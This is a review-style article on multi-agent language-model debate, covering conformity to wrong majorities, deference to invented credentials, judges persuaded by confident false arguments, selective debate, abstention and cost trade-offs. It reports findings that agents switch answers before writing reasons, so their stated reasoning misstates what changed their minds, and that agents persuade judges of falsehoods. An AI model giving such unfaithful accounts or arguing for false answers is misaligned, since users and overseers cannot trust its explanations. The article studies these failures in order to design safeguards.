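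Agents that began in a correct majority reached the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on. Agents that began in a wrong majority did so in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and 3.6% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low figures to majority pressure. But the agents in a wrong majority had made the mistake themselves, so they may have stuck to their own view rather than yielded to pressure. Agents in the minority kept a right answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one, which is some evidence for this. Whatever the cause, an agent that is alone in being right is unlikely to persuade weak partners. The few changes in which agents escaped a wrong majority were the ones most strongly associated with solving the puzzle, especially when there were more characters.

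In this experiment, the share of four-character puzzles that the group solved rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it, and the share of eight-character puzzles from 3.3% to 36.0%. However, the debate also made the agents go back over the puzzle one character at a time, which would probably have helped an agent working alone. Without a control in which agents review their answers without debating, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the other agents. GPT-5, a stronger model than most of the debaters, also settled any ties, which may account for some of the gain.

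### Agreement that adds little evidence

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran a reflection control in *Who Convinced Whom?*. They used three copies of one model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B), which answered each question and then revised their answers three times. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety, and 1,700 of them had an expected answer.

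The main results concern accuracy and wrong unanimity, which means that all the agents end on the same wrong answer. The differences are in percentage points:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus vote on initial answers | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection control | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

The gains in accuracy are small, and the comparison favours debate. Batra and colleagues describe the vote as matched for computation, but it counts only the three initial answers, while the debate made 12 calls. A vote on 12 separate answers might have done as well as the debate. They did avoid another bias towards debate by leaving out questions on which the software couldn't read one of the answers. Including these would have raised debate's lead to about three points, because unreadable answers were most common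 in the first round and would have counted against the vote.

The results also differ by subject. On knowledge and reasoning questions, debate raised Qwen's accuracy from 87.8% to 88.9% but lowered Llama's from 75.7% to 71.6%. Llama's debates ended in a unanimous wrong answer on 22.9% of these questions, compared with 11.0% for the reflection control.

Discussion can raise both accuracy and how often all the agents agree on a wrong answer, because it often turns a 2–1 split into a 3–0 agreement without changing the group's answer. If the majority was wrong, the user no longer sees the disagreement that might have prompted a check. When a 2–1 split became unanimous, the agents settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. When the initial majority was wrong, all three agents ended up giving that wrong answer in 76% of debates on both Qwen and Llama,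 compared with 54% of cases on Qwen and 43% on Llama when the agents revised alone.

Longer debates removed almost all remaining disagreement. Batra and colleagues ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds and looked at those on which the agents initially disagreed. By the end, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose agents revised alone. By the usual formula for the effective number of voters, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones, and three agents that revised alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

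A number close to 1 means that three matching answers at the end of a long debate deserve about as much trust as one of them. It doesn't mean that the debate did harm, because any procedure that makes all the agents agree will score about 1, even if they usually agree on the truth. In the twelve-round debates, however, the agreed answer was often wrong. On initially disputed questions, Qwen's debates ended with every agent giving the same wrong answer 40.0% of the time, compared with 20.9% for its reflecting agents, but these figures come from only about 45 groups and are very uncertain.

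### What an agent responds to

Batra and colleagues then looked at single agents to find out when and why they gave way. In one experiment, they stopped an agent just after it had read the others' messages, before it wrote any reasoning, and forced it to choose an option. They then compared this choice with the answer the agent gave when it was allowed to finish. The table covers only agents that ended up changing their answer, and shows how often the forced choice already matched the new answer:

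| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading other agents | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| In the reflection control | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

In about half or more of the cases, then, the agent had in effect switched its answer before it wrote a reason for switching. An agent's statement that it "re-examined the calculation" and found its mistake is therefore weak evidence of what changed its answer. The effect was clearly smaller on Llama, and on all three models a large share of changes formed only while the agent was writing.

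The arguments an agent reads matter more than the ones it writes. When Qwen agents saw only the other agents' final answers, their odds of choosing a disagreeing agent's answer over their own rose by a factor of about 1.8. When they saw the others' reasoning with the final answer removed, the odds rose by a factor of about 3.7. This suggests that arguments influence an agent more than the number of agents who disagree with it, but the two effects aren't fully separated, since a reader can usually tell from the reasoning which answer it supports.

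To test deference, Batra and colleagues added an invented description to a message and left its text unchanged. The description gave the author's status, either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, and the author's track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of adopting the message's answer, calculated from the published figures:

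| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| From poor to strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

A professor with a poor record had less influence than an author with no description. It seems sensible for an agent to give more weight to past accuracy than to a title, but these agents could not check the record, so a false claim of reliability would have worked as well as a true one.

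Agents also gave more weight to messages labelled as their own. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another agent's message as the receiving agent's own previous answer, the odds of the agent choosing that answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the message elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in an experiment that followed Asch's design: scripted agents unanimously gave a wrong answer to a factual question. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the group's wrong answer on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when that answer was hidden. This result is for one model, but the effect is large and comes from a detail that many people would overlook when writing debate software.

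In the same experiment, each question depended on an intermediate fact that the researchers could detect in the model's internal activity. Agents that gave in to the majority often still represented the fact behind their original answer, even with that answer hidden. An agent's final answer can therefore conceal a disagreement still present in the model. Artificially strengthening the signal for this fact brought agents back to their original answer in the two Qwen models but not in the other two.

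### When the better argument is false

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested how a judge chooses between a correct answer explained calmly and a false one argued confidently. For each question in TruthfulQA, one agent explained the correct answer in a neutral tone. Another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, under instructions to admit no doubt. A third agent read both in random order, picked one and rated its own confidence. All three ran on the same model, and the first two did not reply to each other. For example, when asked whether sharks can get cancer, which they can, the persuasive agent might insist that their unique immune systems prevent it.

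To count a confident mistake as worse than a hesitant one, Agarwal and Khanna multiplied the judge's stated confidence by the probability that the model gave to its choice. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92, for example, give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Their measure is the share of the judge's total confidence that went to false answers. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions with an average confidence of 0.9, and right on the other 80 with an average of 0.6. Its error rate is 20%, but its weighted figure is 18 / (18 + 48), or 27%.

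In tests of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, even the smaller ones could persuade a judge to choose a false answer, often with high confidence. Judges made the fewest confident mistakes when each agent could write up to 90 or 120 words. Most of the models did worse on ordinary questions than on questions designed to trick them.

The experiment can't show that the confident style caused the mistakes, because the forceful agent always argued for the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna did not swap the styles or have both agents write calmly. TruthfulQA's false answers are also popular misconceptions, so the judge may have favored them before reading any arguments.

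Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. Their questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. In the debates, two agents who had the full story argued for different answers over three rounds. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions. There were two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%:

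| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two opposing debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

To make an agent more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most convincing. The added persuasiveness made judges more accurate when two agents debated but less accurate when a single agent advised them. In the debates, it helped the agent with the right answer more than its opponent. A single adviser with a wrong answer had no opponent to point out what it had left out.

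The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Agarwal and Khanna | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who tries to persuade | Only the agent with the false answer | Both agents |
| Replies | None | Three rounds, with each side seeing the other's earlier arguments |
| Evidence | Whatever the agents assert | Quotations that software checks against the story |
| Judge | Same model as the agents | A model or person without access to the story |

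The checked quotations are probably the most important difference. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, the agent with the wrong answer could invent its own version of the story, and the judge could not tell. When human judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the agent with the right answer had argued weakly, often by picking poor quotations.

When agents debate facts from memory, they have no verified evidence, and no agent is assigned to defend the right answer once it is in the minority. This setup is therefore closer to Agarwal and Khanna's test than to Khan and colleagues'. Giving the agents a search tool and using software to confirm that each quotation appears in its source would bring the debate closer to the conditions in which persuasion helped.

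Small models can mislead one another even when they have a reference answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had groups of three models use one to judge whether a solution was correct. In every set-up they tried, the debate scored below its strongest member alone. The best debate, between copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.0%, against 87.8% for a single copy. The best debate between different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that an agent that had been right can adopt another's confident wrong verdict during the critique step. A member that deliberately misleads the others also lowers a group's accuracy.

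### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to save the agents' initial answers and count them before any discussion. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, which covered both groups of identical models and mixed groups, the vote on the initial answers was more accurate than the vote after debate in 21 of 30 comparisons. The saved answers also show how far the agents agreed before they influenced each other. If the initial answers were A, A and B and the final ones are A, A and A, the user should treat the result as a 2–1 vote. Whenever debate overturns the initial majority, the software can flag the question so that someone can look up the answer.

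Limiting the number of rounds also makes sense. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, 70% to 90% of groups, depending on the model, made no changes after the first revision. Wu and colleagues found that a second pass through the puzzle did not significantly improve accuracy, and many of Wynn and colleagues' groups got worse as debate continued.

Removing model names, job titles and claims of expertise from messages is also safer, because agents respond to these labels but can't check them. The evidence is indirect, since Batra and colleagues measured how labels shift an agent's choice but didn't test whether removing them makes a group more accurate. Showing a track record measured on graded questions might help, if it is accurate and relevant. The agent's own earlier answer, however, should stay visible and clearly labelled, because Qwen3.5-4B gave in readily without it.

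The case for hiding agents' confidence scores from one another is weaker. When Wu and colleagues let agents see these scores, accuracy did not change significantly. Hiding them is still a reasonable default for models that report high confidence whether or not they are right. Sharing them may be worthwhile with Zhu and colleagues' method, which trains agents to report confidence more accurately.

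On graded questions, the software should log every change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, along with the messages the agent had just read. Both counts and rates are useful. Suppose an agent starts out right on 80 questions and wrong on 20, then loses 4 of its right answers and corrects 3 of its wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, even though it corrected 15% of its errors and lost only 5% of its right answers. Such an agent responds to good arguments but has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so it may be better to consult the others only when its initial answer is doubtful. If most losses happen when no other agent shares its answer, the tester can rerun those questions with the others' reasoning removed, to see whether being outnumbered is enough to change its answer.

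A last safeguard is to look for cases where the minority is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates between GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. After two rounds of discussion, the models were still split 2–1 on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Picking the right side of every split would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

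He and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to overrule the majority. It doesn't read the debate as a language model would. It uses 22 measurements, such as how many endorsements each side's reasoning received, whether the minority held its position throughout, and how GPT-4o rated the arguments. They compared it with always siding with the minority, and with asking GPT-4o to read the whole debate and choose:

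| Method | Helpful reversals | Harmful reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| He and colleagues' classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The harmful reversals may be overstated, because the figure of 511 includes every split in which the minority was wrong, and in some of those the majority may have been wrong too. Even so, the result is a warning against letting another language model settle the dispute. The judge found more of the correct minorities than the classifier did, but more than half of its reversals were mistakes.

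The classifier's gain is less certain than it looks. He and colleagues chose how cautious it should be separately for each set of questions, using the same predictions they then scored. With one setting for all the questions, also chosen after seeing the results, the gain fell to 1.1 points. Eleven of the 39 helpful reversals came from GSM8K, where the majority vote scored only 70.8%. GPT-4o mini alone scored above 90% on that benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the sample may have been unusually hard, or something may have gone wrong in the debates or the scoring. Without GSM8K, the gain would be 1.2 points. On TruthfulQA, the most factual of the six sets, the classifier reversed three decisions, all correctly, and missed the other 18 correct minorities.

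Training such a classifier also takes a lot of graded material. He and colleagues needed 1,754 questions to collect 686 splits. Someone starting from scratch would need more, because they would have to set the level of caution on one group of questions and measure the gain on another.

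## Deciding when the extra calls are worth it

Extra model calls are worth paying for when the errors they remove would have cost more than the calls. To work this out, someone running a question-answering system needs the price of each method, its accuracy on graded questions, and an estimate of what a wrong answer costs.

### The cost of removing an error

Suppose a service charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A question with its instructions takes 200 tokens and an answer takes 400. One call then costs $0.0044, or $4.40 per thousand questions, and a vote over five samples costs $22.00 per thousand questions.

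Each round of a debate costs more than the last because the agents read everything written so far. With three agents, the initial answers cost $13.20 per thousand questions. In the first exchange, each agent reads the question and all three answers (1,400 tokens), and the three updates cost $20.40. In the second exchange, each agent also reads those updates (2,600 tokens in total), and the next three updates cost $27.60.

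The accuracies behind this table are invented too. The last column divides the extra cost over a single call by the number of errors removed:

| Method | Calls per question | Cost per 1,000 questions | Errors per 1,000 | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | $4.40 | 200 | |
| Five-sample vote | 5 | $22.00 | 160 | $0.44 |
| Debate, one exchange | 6 | $33.60 | 150 | $0.58 |
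| Debate, two exchanges | 9 | $61.20 | 145 | $1.03 |
| One call to a model at three times the price | 1 | $13.20 | 120 | $0.11 |

If a wrong answer costs $1, the operator should choose the vote over the one-exchange debate. Moving from the vote to the debate costs another $11.60 and removes only ten more errors, at $1.16 each. The debate averages $0.58 per error removed only because that figure includes the many errors the cheaper vote would also remove. A second exchange costs $5.52 for each further error it removes. In this example, the stronger model is a better purchase than any of these options, so the comparison should include it.

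Debate also takes longer. The five samples in a vote can run at the same time, but each exchange in a debate has to wait for the slowest answer from the previous one.

### Debating only the doubtful questions

The easiest way to save calls is to skip the debate when the initial answers agree. Suppose three initial answers match on 700 of the 1,000 questions, and debating those 700 would change nothing. Debating only the other 300 costs $19.32 in total instead of $33.60 and leaves the same 150 errors.

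A vote can also stop early. If the first three of five samples agree, the last two can't change the result, so the software needs to draw them only for the 300 disputed questions. This gives the same answers as the full vote for $15.84 instead of $22.00. The early-stopping vote costs $0.29 per error removed, and the selective debate costs $0.30. A fair test of selective debate should therefore include an early-stopping vote, but the studies below compare selective debate only with votes of a fixed size.

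Another trigger for debate is one agent's low confidence in its own answer. Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, average the probabilities of the tokens in an agent's response and start a three-agent debate only if the average falls below a threshold. Across five models and two reasoning benchmarks, their method made between 1.0 and 3.6 calls per question, compared with six for a full debate and nine for self-consistency. Its accuracy was usually similar or better.

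Some of those gains can't come from debate. On StrategyQA with Llama 3.3 70B, the method averaged 1.07 calls per question, which means only about three of the 229 questions went to debate. Yet it got five more questions right than the single agent, so at least two of the five must have another cause, such as a difference in the prompt.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, argue that confidence alone is a poor trigger because wrong answers often get high scores. Their agent answers the question, argues against its own answer, and rates both sides. A small classifier then looks at 41 features of this response, including hedging words, and decides whether to start a debate. They trained it on two question sets that they did not use in the test. These are the results on MedQA with Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the last column calculated from the other two:

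| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Extra tokens per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.6% | 653 | |
| Five-sample vote | 77.3% | 3,482 | 404,000 |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% | 4,034 | 64,000 |
| Debate when confidence is below 0.8 | 79.2% | 1,161 | 20,000 |
| Debate when the classifier advises it | 82.0% | 1,300 | 12,000 |

The classifier sent 13.5% of the questions to debate. Debating every question would have corrected 11.9% of the answers and introduced errors in 6.6%, while the selected debates corrected 7.1% and introduced errors in 1.7%. Selection therefore lost about 40% of the corrections but avoided about 74% of the new errors.

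The vote may have been unfairly weak in this comparison. Fan and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 by default, so repeated answers would differ little and a vote could correct few errors. Their largest gain, from 71.3% to 84.8% on GSM8K, is also doubtful, because the same model scored 88.4% alone when Yoa and colleagues tested it on variations of GSM8K problems. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, so their classifier may partly have been detecting unfinished answers.

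The leader in Yoa and colleagues' method counts as unsure if any token in its final answer has a low probability or if the probabilities are widely spread. A devil's advocate then attacks its solution. If the leader is still unsure after revising, a second agent offers hints, and a third can then give expert advice. On the maths set MATH-500, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
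|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Seven-sample vote | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate on every question | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Leader consults when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The method matched the vote's score with about a fifth of the tokens. Running it five times and taking a vote scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, slightly better than the ordinary vote with nearly the same number of tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini, however, all four methods scored between 73.0% and 74.2%, so the extra calls improved accuracy very little. On the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, the method scored 65.2% and the vote 62.7%, a difference of about five questions.

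The token savings depend on the model. Llama 3 8B's answers were uncertain more often, so the method used about 4.6 times as many tokens as a single agent, compared with 1.8 times for GPT-4.1 mini.

They also depend on the threshold. When Yoa and colleagues raised the share of questions that triggered a consultation from 21% to 43%, accuracy stayed between 74.1% and 75.1%, but token use rose by about 70%. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), where agents classified how one argument relates to another, raising the confidence threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the share of cases debated from 14% to 48% and lowered the quality of the results. At 0.70, debate corrected 84 answers and spoiled 48. Debating all 2,407 cases corrected 249 and spoiled 236, a net gain of only 13 from seven times as many debates.

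Debates can still waste calls after they start. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two agents running on different models debate the questions that an initial check leaves unresolved. The software ends the debate and passes the question to another stage if the agents keep trading answers or if neither changes its answer. The paper also reports that adding more agents to the debate sharply raised token use for little extra accuracy.

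### Errors that never trigger a check

Like the two-stage verifier method, selective debate misses wrong answers that the agents share or that the first agent gives with confidence. In Yoa and colleagues' maths tests, 14.5% of the answers in the highest confidence band were wrong. They argue that forcing a debate on such questions would achieve little, because copies of one model have the same weaknesses and tend to confirm its answer. Fan and colleagues found the same problem on the short factual questions in MMLU, where wrong answers often sounded fluent and confident. Debate corrected the answers to 3.4% of questions, but their classifier skipped another 3.5% that debate would have corrected.

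Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four models from different families all agreed on an answer and were still wrong 23.1% of the time on GPQA and 29.8% on MMLU-Pro. Operators can measure this in their own systems by fact-checking a random sample of, say, 100 unanimous answers.

### Declining to answer

When agents disagree, the system can also decline to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends reporting such a system's coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

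A single score can hide the trade-off between coverage and risk. Suppose the three initial answers in the running example are unanimous on 700 questions, of which 665 are right, and that a vote gets 165 of the other 300 right. Answering everything gives 830 right answers and 170 wrong ones. Declining the disputed questions gives 665 right and 35 wrong, which lowers coverage from 100% to 70% and risk from 17% to 5%. Yet the two policies score almost the same, 660 and 630, if the score is right answers minus wrong ones. Declining avoids 135 errors but gives up 165 right answers, so it is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

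Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, developed two ways of using feedback from models to decide when one should decline to answer. In the cooperative method, several reviewers comment on a proposed answer, and a judge model accepts or rejects it. The reviewers can be other models, or the same model after it has written background passages on different subjects. In the competitive method, other models write alternative answers with supporting passages. The original model answers again after reading each passage, and the system declines if the answer changes in most cases.

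They tested these methods on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT, all of which are now old. On four question sets, one of the two methods had the lowest risk in nine of 12 combinations of model and question set. The table shows what this cost for ChatGPT on MMLU. The figures are per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores:

| Method | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
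|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline if samples agree too little | 61 | 19 | 7 | 13 |
| Reviews by other models | 50 | 14 | 20 | 16 |
| Reviews by the same model | 54 | 10 | 17 | 19 |
| Challenges from other models | 32 | 2 | 38 | 28 |

With challenges from other models, ChatGPT gave only two wrong answers but left 66 questions unanswered, 38 of which it would have got right. This may suit a medical reference service but would frustrate most users of a search engine. The table also compares methods that answered different shares of the questions. A stricter rule for agreement between samples would have reduced errors too, so these figures don't show that challenges are the better signal.

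Refusals can also be uneven across regions. Feng and colleagues asked models about elections held in 2023. The models should have declined to answer because their training data ended too early to cover them, but they declined less often when the election was in Africa or Asia.

Later work gives a clearer view of the trade. *LLMs as a Jury* reports coverage and accuracy for its four-model panel on maths and science problems, in percent:

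| Test | Accuracy, answering everything | Coverage, all four agree | Accuracy | Coverage, at least three agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.6 | 85.0 | 99.5 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 53.4 | 92.5 | 71.8 | 88.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

On OlympiadBench, requiring three matching answers instead of four adds about 18 accepted answers per 100 questions, and roughly 14 of those are right. Whether to accept them depends on how harmful the wrong ones would be. The perfect scores on AIME are based on very few problems, since the 2024 exams had only 30.

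Counting matching answers also discards information about how the agents disagree. *DiscoUQ* (2026) describes a statistical model that uses features of the disagreement to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. With a target of 95% accuracy, these estimates allowed the system to answer 65.6% of the questions on MMLU, compared with 40.4% when counting votes. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 77.5% and 57.2%.

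A second model can help decide which questions to decline, even without a vote. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines disagreement among a model's own answers with disagreement between that model and others. Using the combined measure to decline the most doubtful 10% of questions on HotpotQA and XSum raised accuracy on the rest by over 1.5 points. Gorbett and Jana found a larger difference when the system answered only a small share of questions. In one pair of models on MMLU, the 20% of answers to which the verifier model assigned the highest probability were almost all right, while the 20% in which the first model had the most confidence were not much more accurate than its answers as a whole.

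### Looking the answer up

Checking a reliable source can catch errors that all the models share, but only if the search finds the right page. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared checking with and without evidence on the same answers, which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B gave to factual questions from six sets. Thirteen detection methods judged the answers without evidence, using signs such as token probabilities or agreement between samples. Four fact-checking methods searched Wikipedia first.

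Neither approach won consistently. The best score without evidence was higher on four of the six sets for Llama and on three for Qwen. That count favours detection without evidence, because it takes the best of 13 methods on one side and the best of four on the other. Averages for individual methods are more useful to someone who has to choose one in advance. These are average AUROC scores over the six sets, calculated from the published results:

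| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with other samples | 0.636 | 0.614 |
| Uncertainty in the model's token probabilities | 0.715 | 0.661 |
| Search, then ask a language model to judge | 0.618 | 0.684 |
| Search, then use a trained classifier | 0.721 | 0.660 |
| Search first, use token uncertainty if no evidence turns up | 0.790 | 0.725 |

The combination in the last row works because the two approaches fail on different questions. When a method of one type was wrong, a method of the other type was right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for another method of the same type.

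Search fails mostly when it misses the relevant page. One model, asked about the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.*, credited Michel Legrand and Al Burton. The fact-checker found nothing about the composer and accepted the answer. When given a passage naming Barry De Vorzon, it rejected the answer. Su and colleagues used a simple keyword search, so a better search engine should improve the results. Detection without evidence errs differently, by flagging true answers because the model could have worded them in many ways.

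Feng and colleagues' system first tried to answer without search, retrieved a document only if it declined, and then decided again whether to answer. With Mistral 7B and challenges from other models, this cut the error rate by 21.2% to 56.6%, depending on the comparison. Giving the model a document for every question was less useful. Accuracy on the answered questions fell slightly, from 73.5% to 72.0%, and when the system relied on the model's stated confidence, it fell from 64.8% to 51.5%.

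Debating agents can search too, but there is little evidence that debate adds much once they do. Ning and colleagues' jury of fact-checkers, for example, did not consistently outperform a single model that could search. Agents that read the same pages can also pick up the same error from them. A fair test would compare the debate against a single agent that makes as many searches as the debating agents make in total.

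### Use in business

Some businesses already check one AI system's output with another. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the market research company GWI. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. Reported consequences included customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%).

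These figures show why businesses want a check, but they don't measure whether a second AI system catches the errors. A company that sells such checks could truthfully report that its models agree on 90% of questions, but models can agree on wrong answers. To tell whether the extra models help, buyers need three results on graded questions: the accuracy of the best single model in the product, the accuracy of a vote that costs the same, and the share of unanimous answers that are wrong.

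### Choosing a method

An operator can make the choice with a few hundred graded questions that resemble those users ask:

1. Estimate the cost of a wrong answer and of leaving a question unanswered.
2. Run each affordable model once on every question. If a stronger model removes errors more cheaply than extra calls would, switch to it first.
3. Draw three answers to each question, from one model or from several of similar accuracy. Measure the error rate separately for unanimous and disputed answers.
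4. Try several treatments on the disputed questions, and compare what each costs for every error it removes.
5. Use the error rate among unanimous answers to decide whether to look those up as well.
6. Test the chosen method on fresh questions, and repeat the test whenever a model changes.

For step 4, suppose that a lookup costs $0.03 and gives the right answer to 80% of the 300 disputed questions in the running example:

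| Treatment | Extra cost | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the three-answer vote | $0 | 165 | 135 | 0 |
| Draw two more samples | $2.64 | 175 | 125 | 0 |
| Debate for one exchange | $6.12 | 185 | 115 | 0 |
| Look up the answer | $9.00 | 240 | 60 | 0 |
| Decline | $0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Looking up the answers removes 75 errors at $0.12 each, while debate removes 20 at $0.31 each. If a search can't find the answers because they are private or very recent, the remaining options are debate, more samples, or declining to answer.

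For step 5, looking up the 700 unanimous answers would cost $21. Only 35 of them are wrong, so each error removed would cost at least $0.60. If a wrong answer costs $1, the lookups cover their cost if they correct at least 21 more answers than they turn from right to wrong.
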